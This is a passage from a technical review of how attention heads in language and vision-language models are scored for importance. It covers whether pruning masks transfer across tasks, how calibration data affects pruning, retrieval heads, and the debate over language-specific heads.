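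In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of separate models by training one BERT model on five tasks together. They scored the heads for each task with Michel and colleagues' gradient score, then removed the top 30% for one task and measured accuracy on all five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each task lost.

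| Top heads removed for | Inference | Paraphrase | Question answering | News topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 25.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Paraphrase | 21.4 | 18.2 | 29.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Question answering | 24.6 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| News topic | 18.0 | 11.4 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Sentiment | 14.4 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Random heads | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

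Every task lost the most accuracy when its own top heads were removed, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of specialisation. But the table also shows a lot of overlap between tasks. Removing another task's top heads always reduced accuracy about three or more times as much as removing random heads. For the inference task, removing the top question-answering heads did almost as much damage as removing its own.

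Li and colleagues summarise such results with a dissociation score. For each task, they take the share of its original performance that remains after removing another task's top heads, and subtract the share that remains after removing its own top heads. They average this difference over the tasks. In BERT models trained on two tasks at a time, the score averaged 12.7% when one task used sentence pairs and the other used single sentences, but only 3.0% when both used the same format.

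To separate the format from the task, they turned the news-topic dataset into a sentence-pair task, where the model judged whether two sentences were about the same topic. If the format were responsible, this should have made the task less distinct from question answering, which also uses pairs. Instead, the dissociation score rose slightly, from 10.1% to 10.6%. Across task pairs, more similar tasks had lower dissociation scores under four different measures of similarity. So task similarity probably explains more of Hao and colleagues' result than the number of sentences does.

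Much of the specialisation seems to come from fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the output layers, most of the dissociation scores were small, and fine-tuning the whole model raised the average by 6.3 percentage points. The scores may also understate some differences. Question answering has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Removing the top heads for any of the three sentence-pair tasks left accuracy between 57% and 62%, so close to guessing that one set of heads could not lower it much more than another.

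These removals address the second question, whether tasks share their top heads. They don't test a pruning mask, because a mask would remove the heads that matter least.

### A test of mask transfer in a vision-language model

*MWOP* (2026) compares both rankings and masks in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model converts an image into tokens and places them before the text, so each of its 784 heads can move information among image tokens, from image tokens to text tokens, and among text tokens. The paper scores these three paths separately, using an absolute gradient score, on four types of task: general questions about images, reasoning, reading text in images (OCR), and locating a described object (grounding).

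| Path | Rank correlation between task types |
|---|---|
| Image to image | 0.88–0.98 |
| Image to text | 0.70–0.93 |
| Text to text | 0.55–0.91 |

The model apparently processes images in much the same way whatever the question, while how it processes text depends more on the task. Reasoning is the outlier on the text-to-text path, where its correlations with the other three types are between 0.55 and 0.60.

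To test whether masks transfer, the researchers chose a mask for each task type using 256 examples of that type. Each mask removed the lowest-scoring 40% of image-to-image paths, 60% of image-to-text paths and 10% of text-to-text paths. They then briefly retrained each pruned model. The next table shows each pruned model's performance as a percentage of an unpruned model's performance after the same extra training.

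| Mask chosen on | General | Reasoning | OCR | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100.2 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 100.2 | 99.5 |
| Reasoning | 97.9 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 96.6 |
| OCR | 99.8 | 98.5 | 100.6 | 100.8 | 99.9 |
| Grounding | 100.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| All four types | 100.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100.3 | 100.0 |
| Random | 96.0 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 81.8 | 89.4 |

Most of the masks transfer well, and differences of about a point are too small to interpret. On grounding, for example, three of the other masks did slightly better than the one chosen for it. The exception is the reasoning mask on OCR, where it kept only 90.3% of performance, no better than a random mask of the same size. On grounding, the same reasoning mask kept 98.8%, while the random mask kept 81.8%.

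Transfer also depends on direction. The OCR mask kept 98.5% of reasoning performance, while the reasoning mask did much worse on OCR. The rank correlation between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

The damage could equally come from the text-to-text paths or the image-to-text paths. The correlations are lower for the text-to-text paths, but the masks removed only 10% of them, and differences in how two tasks rank the other 90% don't affect the mask. The correlations are higher for the image-to-text paths, but the masks removed 60% of them. Transferring the mask for one path at a time would show which is responsible.

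The mask for all four types gives each path its best rank on any of them, so it keeps every path that ranks high enough on at least one type of task. In the earlier example with 100 heads, this rule would keep the head that is last on task A and first on task B, while averaging the two ranks would put it in the middle. The combined mask retained at least 99.5% on every type of task, but it used four times as many examples as each of the other masks and was only slightly better overall than the OCR mask.

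Scores for whole heads would hide some of these patterns. On OCR, 29% of the heads in the bottom half for one path were also in the bottom half for both of the others, close to the 25% expected if the paths were unrelated. Pruning whole heads can therefore remove a path that matters along with two that don't. When the researchers removed 30% of heads without retraining, the model kept 49% of its grounding performance, compared with 95% when they removed 30% of each path separately. On general questions, the two figures were 96% and nearly 100%. Even when the mask is chosen for the right task, the same amount of pruning reduces performance much more on some tasks than on others.

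*MWOP* also shows that scores can become outdated as pruning proceeds. It removed attention paths first, then pruned 40% of the MLP channels used for image tokens. Performance averaged 94.1% with channel rankings from the original model and 100.0% with rankings recalculated after the attention paths were removed.

### Heads that change most during fine-tuning

To compare tasks, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ALPS*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models and scored each head by how far its weights had moved, rather than by its effect on the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 10% of heads whose weights moved most overlapped notably between general instruction-following and code, perhaps because the code dataset contained many instructions in ordinary language. The heads for maths were more distinct, and a few heads were prominent in all three tasks.

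These results show which heads change most during training, not which heads the finished model depends on. A head can change a lot because a task requires something new from it, while a head that was already essential may hardly change. "Pruning" in this paper also means freezing a head's weights during further training, so every head remains active when the model is used.

To test whether the selected heads could be reused, Chen and colleagues trained them on a second dataset for the same task and kept the other heads frozen. The scores below are averages over the three tasks.

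| Model | All heads trained | Random 10% trained | Selected 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.1 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 33.8 | 34.7 |

The selected heads did best in all three models, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that they transfer. In the two larger models, though, the advantage over random heads was less than a point, and random heads did better on code in the 3B model and on maths in the 8B model. Most of the improvement over full training in the 3B model seems to come from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. The experiment also doesn't use the maths heads for code or the code heads for maths, so it can't show how much the differences between the two sets matter.

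### Literal and non-literal retrieval

When a model has to find a fact in a long text, which heads look important depends on how the question relates to the text. Suppose the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower. A model can answer "Where does Yuki live?" by copying the words "Eiffel Tower", but to answer "Who lives in Paris?" it has to connect Paris with the Eiffel Tower.

A common method finds "retrieval heads" by counting how often the model's next token is the one a head attends to most in the relevant passage. This works for copying, but on the second question a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", which the method would not count.

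*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* instead scores heads by what they write. Let u_y be the vector that turns the model's final state into the logit of the answer token y. In the notation used earlier, the direct contribution of head h to that logit from source position j is

φ_j = a_h(i, j) · (x_j · W_h) · u_y

The LOCOS score sums φ_j over the relevant passage and subtracts the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position therefore scores zero.

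The researchers calculated both scores for Qwen3-8B and ablated the highest-ranked heads by fixing each head's query vector at its average value. The query vector helps determine where a head attends. They then tested the model on 800 new non-literal questions and measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with the correct one and runs from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

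| Heads chosen by | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS, non-literal questions | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score, literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, non-literal questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads in the last row of the table were chosen with the same copying score, but on non-literal questions. Ablating them did even less damage than ablating the heads chosen on literal questions, which suggests that the literal questions were not the only problem. Using better data doesn't help if the copying score can't detect what the heads are doing.

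LOCOS does better only partly because it accounts for what a head writes. A simpler method kept the contrast between the passage and the rest of the text but used only attention weights, and ablating its top 50 heads still lowered the score to 0.148. This method did about as well as LOCOS in two of the six models tested. In Gemma 3 27B, it did better, lowering the score to 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

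The two kinds of retrieval also share heads, so the rankings don't cleanly separate copying heads from inference heads. Ablating the heads that LOCOS selected on non-literal questions hurt literal retrieval too in five of the six models, though less severely.

On two harder tests that the researchers had not used to score heads, the results depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on a test of tracking objects through a story. But in both Gemma 3 models and OLMo 3.1 32B, ablating the literal-copying heads lowered accuracy on the first test more than ablating the LOCOS heads did. On the second test, ablating the literal-copying heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. Overall, ablating the LOCOS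 heads lowered accuracy the most in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

The top heads in the LOCOS ranking are also more reliable as a group than individually. LOCOS and activation patching shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B.

Changing the length of the text may affect head importance less than changing the kind of question. *SEAL* (2025) removed heads one at a time from LongChat-7B and tested whether the model could find a number of up to five digits in a long list. Some removals raised or lowered accuracy by about 20% or more, and the effects were consistent between medium and long texts.

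Researchers disagree about whether retrieval heads matter for maths. Ablating the LOCOS heads barely affected simple sums such as 47 + 23 or questions about facts the model had memorised. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked the top 50 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on maths word problems fell from 60.7% to 13.1%. Masking random heads lowered it only to 42.0%. Masking the same retrieval heads reduced the reading comprehension score less, from 31.7 to 23.5.

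Both results could be right, because a word problem requires the model to find numbers in the question and later in its own working, while 47 + 23 requires almost no searching. But the studies also use different models and different ways of finding heads. Masking random heads lowered the score on the word problems by 18.7 points, so that test is sensitive to damage of any kind. Ablating the same heads in one model on both kinds of maths would show whether the need to search explains the difference.

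### Calibration data for pruning

Pruning masks for large language models usually depend on a small sample of text called calibration data. Williams and Aletras, in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), concluded that the choice of calibration data can substantially affect a compressed model's performance. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) describes the changes they found in average accuracy on general tests as only modest, and argues that the averages hide larger changes in specific abilities. Across 15 sources of calibration data, text that was harder to predict tended to preserve general ability better but maths and code worse. This work removes individual weights, so its results may not hold for heads, but averages can hide similar differences when larger parts of a model are removed.

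*GRASPrune* (2026) removes larger structures from Llama 2 7B. When the researchers chose what to remove using three text collections, average accuracy varied only between 0.594 and 0.621. They also tested the calibration data for a later step, which rescales the parts that remain. Using text from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text, instead of Wikipedia lowered the loss on Penn Treebank text by about 1.2 nats. But it also lowered average accuracy on the question-answering tests from 0.614 to 0.586, so the better calibration data depends on whether one measures loss on that text or accuracy.

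Average accuracy can hide poor transfer to individual tests. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) used the training data for one task to decide which layers to remove, then tested the model on another. It counted the transfer as good if the model kept at least 90% of the performance it would have had if the layers had been chosen with the second task's own data. By this standard, no other task's data transferred well to MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, or to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper suggests that the yes-or-no format may make BoolQ unusually sensitive to pruning.

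Calibration text that looks better to a person isn't necessarily better for pruning. In *NIRVANA* (2025), a well-structured and factually correct sample gave notably worse results than another, and adding more examples didn't reliably help. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) argues that models trained to reason step by step need calibration data that reflects the text they generate while reasoning, because calibrating on ordinary web pages and encyclopedia articles can give wrong estimates of which parts of the model matter.

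### What predicts transfer

Heads that matter on one dataset usually matter on another dataset for the same task, and Li and colleagues found more sharing between similar tasks. But similarity alone can't explain why a mask transfers in one direction and not the other. Transfer may depend more on whether the first task uses everything the second one requires. Reading a document in an image probably requires much of the visual processing used to answer a reasoning question about a diagram, along with fine detail that the diagram question may not require. This would explain why the OCR mask worked for reasoning while the reasoning mask failed on OCR, though *MWOP* doesn't test the explanation.

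Which tasks group together also seems to depend on the method. Chen and colleagues measured which heads change during fine-tuning and found that code resembled general instruction-following more than it resembled maths. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* measured the damage from removing weights and found that the calibration text that preserved general ability tended to harm performance on both code and maths. Neither measurement shows whether a head mask chosen on general text would work for code.

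Transfer also depends on how much is pruned and whether the model is retrained afterward. A mask that removes 10% of heads may transfer only because the model can lose that many on either task with little harm, and the masks for the same two tasks could differ greatly at 50%. Retraining can repair some of the damage from a poor mask. Even the random mask in the LLaVA experiment kept 89% of the original performance after retraining, so the high figures for the other masks don't show that the model could do without the removed paths before retraining.

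## Heads tied to one language or domain

A pruning mask can fail to transfer because some heads matter only on certain kinds of text. Researchers have found heads that matter mainly for code, arithmetic or text in languages other than English. They disagree about whether any heads are specific to a single language.

### How a head can be idle

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't switch off, but it can put most of that weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) show that the vector a head takes from a sink token is much shorter than the vectors it takes from other tokens.

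Suppose this vector has length 0.05 for the first token and 1 for every other token. If the head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, the length of its output is at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.1. If it puts no weight on the first token, its output can be ten times as long. Zeroing the head therefore changes little when most of its weight is on the first token.

Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. Each training sequence began with a start marker. The next token usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger tokens it was a copy of the token just before the trigger. The trained head attended mostly to the start marker, except at triggers, where it attended to the token to be copied. Removing the attention layer made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but didn't affect the other predictions.

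They explain that a head goes idle where the model can predict well without it and information from earlier tokens would only make the prediction worse. Training then moves the head's attention to the start marker and shrinks the vector it takes from that marker, and each change reinforces the other.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in head 16.25 of Llama 2 7B, which was idle on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head raised the loss substantially on the code but hardly at all on the articles. Head 16.28 was more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub, and head 16.20 showed no difference. They focused on head 16.25 because it was easy to interpret, so the example doesn't show how common such heads are.

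A head tied to one language or domain can get a low score on mixed text, as head X did in the earlier example. Guo and colleagues estimate that code made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training data, so an effect of 0.05 nats on code and zero on other text would average at most 0.004 nats over the training mix.

The type of ablation also matters. Suppose a head adds the same vector v at every code token and nothing in ordinary prose. Zero ablation correctly shows no effect on prose. Replacing the head's output with its average over equal amounts of code and prose adds v/2 at every prose token, and any damage this causes makes the head look important for prose, even though it does nothing there. Using a separate average for each domain avoids this problem, but the ablation then has no effect on code either, because the head's output on code always equals its average there.

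### Code, arithmetic and non-English text

Ferrando and Voita used the method they had applied to the IOI and greater-than tasks to measure the average importance of each head in Llama 2 7B across domains. They used about 1,000 sentences per domain. The domains were web text, code, arithmetic problems, and a set of sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish.

Their score measures how much of the residual stream comes from each head. If several vectors z_j add up to a new vector y, the score starts from

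proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z_j‖, 0)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. The vector y − z_j is what remains without the contribution z_j, so the proximity is the amount by which y shrinks when that contribution is removed. Dividing by the total for all contributions gives each one's share.

This takes only one run of the model per text, but it doesn't test whether the prediction would change without the head. It also gives zero to a contribution that mainly cancels something already in the stream, since y would be longer without that contribution. A head that erases information in this way could still be important.

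The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. The important heads also differed between addition, code and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but several heads were active for only one of them. If these scores reflect which heads each task requires, pruning the lowest-scoring heads on web text would remove some of the most important heads for addition.

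Ferrando and Voita also examined what some of these heads can write by splitting each head's matrix W_h into separate directions and listing the tokens that each direction promotes.

| Head | Domain where it is important | Examples of promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 19.17 | Code | "return", "returns", "function" |
| 17.25 | Code | "filename", "Xcode", "Java", "Android" |
| 23.6 | Non-English text | Pieces of words in several languages |
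| 13.17 | Non-English text | "Sydney", "Queensland", "£" |

Head 17.25 has separate directions for Apple software, Java and Android, so it seems to serve programming in general rather than one particular language. To test whether a head is specific to Python or Java, a researcher could write the same programs in both languages and compare the head's effect on each. If the programs were unrelated, a difference in the head's effect could come from what the programs do rather than from the language.

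Domain labels can be misleading. Head 13.17, for example, is important on non-English text, but many of the tokens it promotes are names of places, including places where people speak English. The label "non-English" describes where the head was important in this comparison, but the head's function may have more to do with geography.

### Heads tied to a topic or type of answer

A head's effect can also vary between topics within ordinary English. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral 7B that produce the names of countries. They ranked heads by how much of each head's output they could reconstruct from the vectors the model uses to predict country names. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs and tested the model on general-knowledge questions.

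Reversing the output of eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more gradually as more heads were reversed, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by the average logit their output gave to country names reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so a head can promote country names without being specific to them. Reversing a head's output is a harsher test than zeroing it, because it makes the head suppress the answers it normally supports.

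Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found heads that favor a false answer over the true one for some types of answer and do the reverse for others. They used prompts that state a falsehood and then leave the same sentence unfinished, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". For each head, they measured the logit it added directly to the false answer minus the logit it added directly to the true one.

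In Pythia 6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the copied falsehood when the answer was a place and the fact when the answer was a language. Its effect averaged only 0.03 over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Head 18.10 also had opposite effects on different categories and averaged 0.00. A ranking by signed mean would place both heads near zero, and Campregher and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have dismissed them as irrelevant for this reason.

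In GPT-2, by contrast, the effects of the most influential heads varied in strength between categories but kept the same sign. Campregher and colleagues take this as a hint that larger models have more specialised heads, but the two models also differ in their training data and in the prompts used to test them.

### Heads for individual languages

Liu and colleagues developed LAHIS, the score that counts only inputs where a head helps, and used it to look for language-specific heads. They scored the heads of three models on Wikipedia articles in seven or ten languages. In each model, a few heads scored much higher than the rest, and most of these were in the lower layers.

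They first looked for heads that matter in every language. In Aya-23-8B, they took the top 4% of heads for each language and kept only those that appeared in all ten lists, about 1% of the model's heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, they used the top 19%, which left about 5% of its heads. They then disabled these heads and had the models summarise news articles. The scores below measure how closely the summaries match human-written ones in meaning.

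| Model | Intact | Random heads disabled | Shared heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 78.5 | 77.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.3 | 66.8 | 49.6 |

Shared heads, which rank near the top for every language, matter more than random ones, but their effect varies by language. Disabling them in Aya lowered the Indonesian score from 68.3 to 47.9, but the Hindi score only from 85.7 to 84.0.

To find language-specific heads, Liu and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each language (about 20 of Aya's 1,024) and excluded the shared ones. They then disabled the remaining heads and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The last column converts the rise in perplexity from disabling a language's own heads into a rise in loss.

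| Model and language | Intact | Random heads disabled | Own heads disabled | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 0.49 |
| Aya, Portuguese | 11.2 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 0.34 |
| Aya, Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 0.34 |
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, Greek | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 0.22 |
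| Mistral 7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 0.12 |

In all 27 combinations of model and language, disabling the selected heads did more damage than disabling random ones. This confirms that LAHIS finds important heads, but doesn't show that they are specific to the language. To test this, Liu and colleagues disabled each language's heads and measured perplexity in every other language too. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when they disabled that language's own heads.

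If each language's loss rises most when its own heads are disabled, that alone does not show that the heads are specific to that language. Suppose disabling the Spanish heads raises the loss by 0.4 nats in Spanish and 0.35 in Portuguese, while disabling the Portuguese heads raises it by 0.3 in Spanish and 0.4 in Portuguese. The results fit this pattern, but both sets of heads are important for both languages. The size of the effect on the other languages therefore matters as much as which effect is largest.

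Two other experiments give better evidence that some heads are linked to a particular language. Mistral 7B often summarised non-English articles in English, even when the instructions were in the article's language. Liu and colleagues disabled some of the top English heads and tested the model on 100 articles in each of five languages. The share of summaries in the right language rose from 35% to 100% for Vietnamese and from 67% to 100% for Spanish. The quality score for Vietnamese rose from 50.2 to 80.3. For Japanese, where 99% of the summaries were already in the right language, the score hardly changed.

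The English heads therefore help the model predict English text but can be harmful when it should write in another language. Liu and colleagues compared the results with the intact model, so also testing random heads would help rule out the possibility that any similar disruption makes the model less likely to switch to English.

In the other experiment, the prompt gave a person's job as "scientist" in Chinese and "teacher" in Hindi, then asked in English what the job was. Across many such prompts, the models' answers initially matched the second statement, which was closer to the question, more often than the first. Strengthening the heads for the first statement's language, or disabling those for the second's, made the answers match the first statement about 10 percentage points more often. The heads seem to influence which language the model draws information from, but most answers didn't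 change.

### Comparing losses across languages

The losses in the perplexity table are averages per token, and the amount of text in a token varies by language. A tokenizer built mainly from English text usually keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. Many of these pieces are easy to predict from the start of the word, which lowers the average loss per token. This probably explains why Mistral has a lower perplexity in Greek than in English, since it is unlikely to be better at Greek.

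Suppose a sentence takes 25 tokens in English and its Greek translation takes 75. Using Mistral's figures, the comparison would look like this:

| | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, intact | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Loss per sentence, intact | 40.6 | 75.3 |
| Rise per token, own heads disabled | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Rise per sentence, own heads disabled | 3.0 | 16.7 |

Greek is much harder than English per sentence, although it looks easier per token. Disabling the heads has about twice as large an effect in Greek as in English per token, and more than five times as large an effect per sentence. The token counts are invented, but the problem arises whenever the same content takes different numbers of tokens in two languages.

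Measuring loss per character or per byte doesn't fully solve this. A Chinese character usually carries more information than a letter. In the most common text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter two and a Thai character three. The fairest comparison uses the same sentences in each language and adds up the loss over each sentence, although a translation may still be less natural than the original.

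The size of a rise in perplexity also depends on how high the perplexity was to begin with. Disabling a language's own heads in Aya raised the loss by 0.34 nats in both Portuguese and Hindi, but perplexity rose by 4.6 in Portuguese and only 1.2 in Hindi because it started higher in Portuguese. Liu and colleagues used rises in perplexity for their tests across languages, so it is safer to compare the effects of different sets of heads on one language than those of one set on different languages.

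Tokenization can also affect which heads rank highest within a language. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita identified "subword merging" heads in the lower layers, which combine information from the pieces of a word. These heads are important at the later pieces of a word and unimportant elsewhere, so they would score higher, on average, in any language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Some heads that appear specific to Greek or Thai may instead be specific to split words. Liu and colleagues found that high-scoring heads are mostly in the lower layers, which would fit this explanation, but they did not test it.

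A simple check would be to compare head importance on ordinary English text and on English text split into smaller tokens. If a head that seemed specific to Greek also became important on the split text, its importance would have more to do with tokenization than with Greek.

### Heads that work across languages

Naufil masked single heads in Aya-23-8B and tested the model on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi to avoid differences in content. Another language model judged whether the answers were right. Naufil sorted the heads by whether they affected only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither.

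Chance could produce much of this sorting. Naufil tested 384 heads and listed 31 that affected only English and 12 that affected neither language, so 43 heads (11%) had no effect on Hindi. If an "effect" means any change in accuracy, about the same share would show no effect if masking each head changed the number of correct Hindi answers at random, with a standard deviation of 3.6 out of 500. The experiment would need repeated measurements or a second set of questions to show that the English-only heads are specific to English.

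*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* studied retrieval heads, which help a model copy information from a long text. The researchers hid a sentence in long texts in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They counted a head as a retrieval head in a language if its copying score in that language was at least 0.01.

| Model | Retrieval heads in any language | In all five | In only one |
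|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 212 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

About half of the retrieval heads passed the threshold in all five languages, and 12% to 26% passed it in just one. These percentages depend on the cutoff, since a head that scores 0.011 in German and 0.009 everywhere else counts as German-only. They also depend on the choice of languages. When the researchers tested Qwen on seven languages, the share of heads that passed in all of them fell and the share that passed in only one rose.

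The study also looked for "retrieval-transition heads", which help the model read a fact in one language and state it in another. The hidden sentence was usually in English and the answer in another language. A separate language model matched each word of the answer to the corresponding word in the hidden sentence, and a head scored highly if it attended to that word as the model wrote its translation.

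These heads are not specific to one language. Among the 50 highest-ranked heads in Qwen, the rankings for different target languages were strongly correlated, typically between 0.61 and 0.95. These rankings had little or no positive correlation with those of ordinary retrieval heads.

The earlier comparison of retrieval heads with random heads on maths word problems also included transition heads. The problems were in English, Chinese, German and Swahili, and the intact Llama 3.1 8B got 60.7% of them right on average.

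| Heads masked | Transition heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.8% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| 25 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 13.1% | 42.0% |

Masking transition heads reduced accuracy by far the most, even though each question and its answer were in the same language. With 25 of them masked, accuracy on the English problems fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. The paper argues that the model reasons in an internal form that isn't tied to the output language and needs these heads to turn the result into words.

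Another possibility is that masking these heads disrupts the model's writing in general. The researchers looked at questions on school and professional subjects that Qwen answered correctly when intact but got wrong under either kind of masking. For German, 64% of the wrong answers were incoherent after masking transition heads, compared with 13% after masking retrieval heads. A model that can't write a coherent solution will fail a maths problem even if it can still do the calculation.

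The masking method may also exaggerate the damage. The paper describes setting all of a head's attention scores to −1,000,000,000 before the softmax to make its attention weights almost zero. But the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, however low they are. If the program follows this description, a masked head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens instead of switching off. An idle head would stop attending to its sink and start adding information from the rest of the text. The random heads received the same treatment, so they are still a useful comparison, but the drops in accuracy may differ from those caused by switching the heads off.

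Masking random heads also lowers accuracy more in some languages than in others. Masking 50 random heads in Llama lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 67.2% in English and from 48.0% to 14.0% in Swahili. A large drop in Swahili accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the masked heads are specific to Swahili, unless masking random heads causes a much smaller drop.

### Why studies disagree about language-specific heads

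Ferrando and Voita found heads tied to non-English text but none tied to individual languages, while Liu and colleagues reported language-specific heads in all three of their models. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

| | Ferrando and Voita | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B | Aya-23-8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B |
| Score | Share of the residual stream | Estimated effect on the loss, counting only help |
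| Text | Sentences in four languages | Wikipedia in seven or ten languages |
| How they found specific heads | Compared importance between languages | Took the top 2% for each language and excluded heads shared by all |

Ferrando and Voita suggest that Llama 2 was trained on too little text in each non-English language to develop separate heads. Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages, so it may well have more specialised heads. But Liu and colleagues also reported language-specific heads in Mistral 7B, which strongly favoured English in the summarisation test, so differences in training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

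A head can contribute little to the residual stream and still have a large effect on the loss if later layers depend on what it writes. A head could also help by suppressing English words, which Ferrando and Voita's score may not capture if the head mainly cancels information already in the stream. LAHIS does not count harmful effects, so a head with no net benefit in Spanish could still rank highly for Spanish.

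Ferrando and Voita compared translations of the same sentences, so differences in topic should have little influence on their results. Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different subjects, so a head that produces the names of Thai places might appear specific to Thai because the Thai Wikipedia mentions those places more often. Ferrando and Voita also tested only three non-English languages, two of which, Italian and Spanish, are closely related. Differences may be easier to find among languages as varied as Chinese, Hindi and Greek.

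Liu and colleagues' selection rule probably explains much of the disagreement. They selected the top 2% of heads for each language and excluded only those that passed the cutoff in every language. Every language has a top 2%, even in a model with no specialisation. A head could be in the top 2% for nine of Aya's ten languages, just miss the cutoff for the tenth, and still count as specific to each of the nine. Ferrando and Voita looked for clear differences in importance between languages, so such a head would not stand out in their comparison.

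The two findings are therefore compatible if some heads matter more for one language than for others, but few or none matter for one language alone. The retrieval results are consistent with this, since many heads work in several languages and fewer pass the threshold in only one. The experiment with English summaries suggests that some heads favour a particular output language, but it doesn't show that they are useless in other languages.

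To settle the question, researchers could score the same model with both methods on translated sentences, then disable each candidate head and measure how much the loss per sentence rises in every language. If disabling a head raised the loss by 0.2 nats in Greek and by almost nothing in other languages, the head would be specific to Greek. If disabling it raised the loss by 0.2 nats in Greek and 0.15 in most other languages, the head could still rank among the top heads for Greek, but calling it a Greek head would be misleading.

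## How to choose, test and report an importance score

The metric, data and aggregation rule should suit the ranking's intended use. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each of three common uses.

| | Pruning a model for a known use | Finding the heads behind one behaviour | Learning what an unknown head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Loss on the right answers, then whatever users care about | Logit difference, with KL as a check | KL and loss at every token |
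| Data | Real inputs of every main type | Paired prompts that differ in one detail, with several contrasts | Thousands of tokens from many kinds of natural text |
| Aggregation | Signed mean for each type of input | Signed mean, ranked by size so that negative heads stay on the list | The whole distribution, especially the largest effects |
| Main risk | The sample leaves out something users need | The contrast prompt or another head hides an important head | The explanation fits only the most striking examples |

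For pruning, the signed mean change in loss estimates how much removing a head hurts performance. An overall mean can hide a large increase in loss on one type of input, such as code, so it's safer to compute a separate mean for each type.

Calibration samples are often small. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* points out that 128 to 256 sequences may determine which weights are kept when more than half are removed. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), a method that trims weight matrices improved sharply as the sample grew from 128 to 512 examples and levelled off beyond 1,024. A method that removes whole layers chose the same layers whichever calibration dataset it used. The examples used for scoring should be separate from those used for testing. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads on 384 to 768 reasoning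 problems that don't appear in its evaluation.

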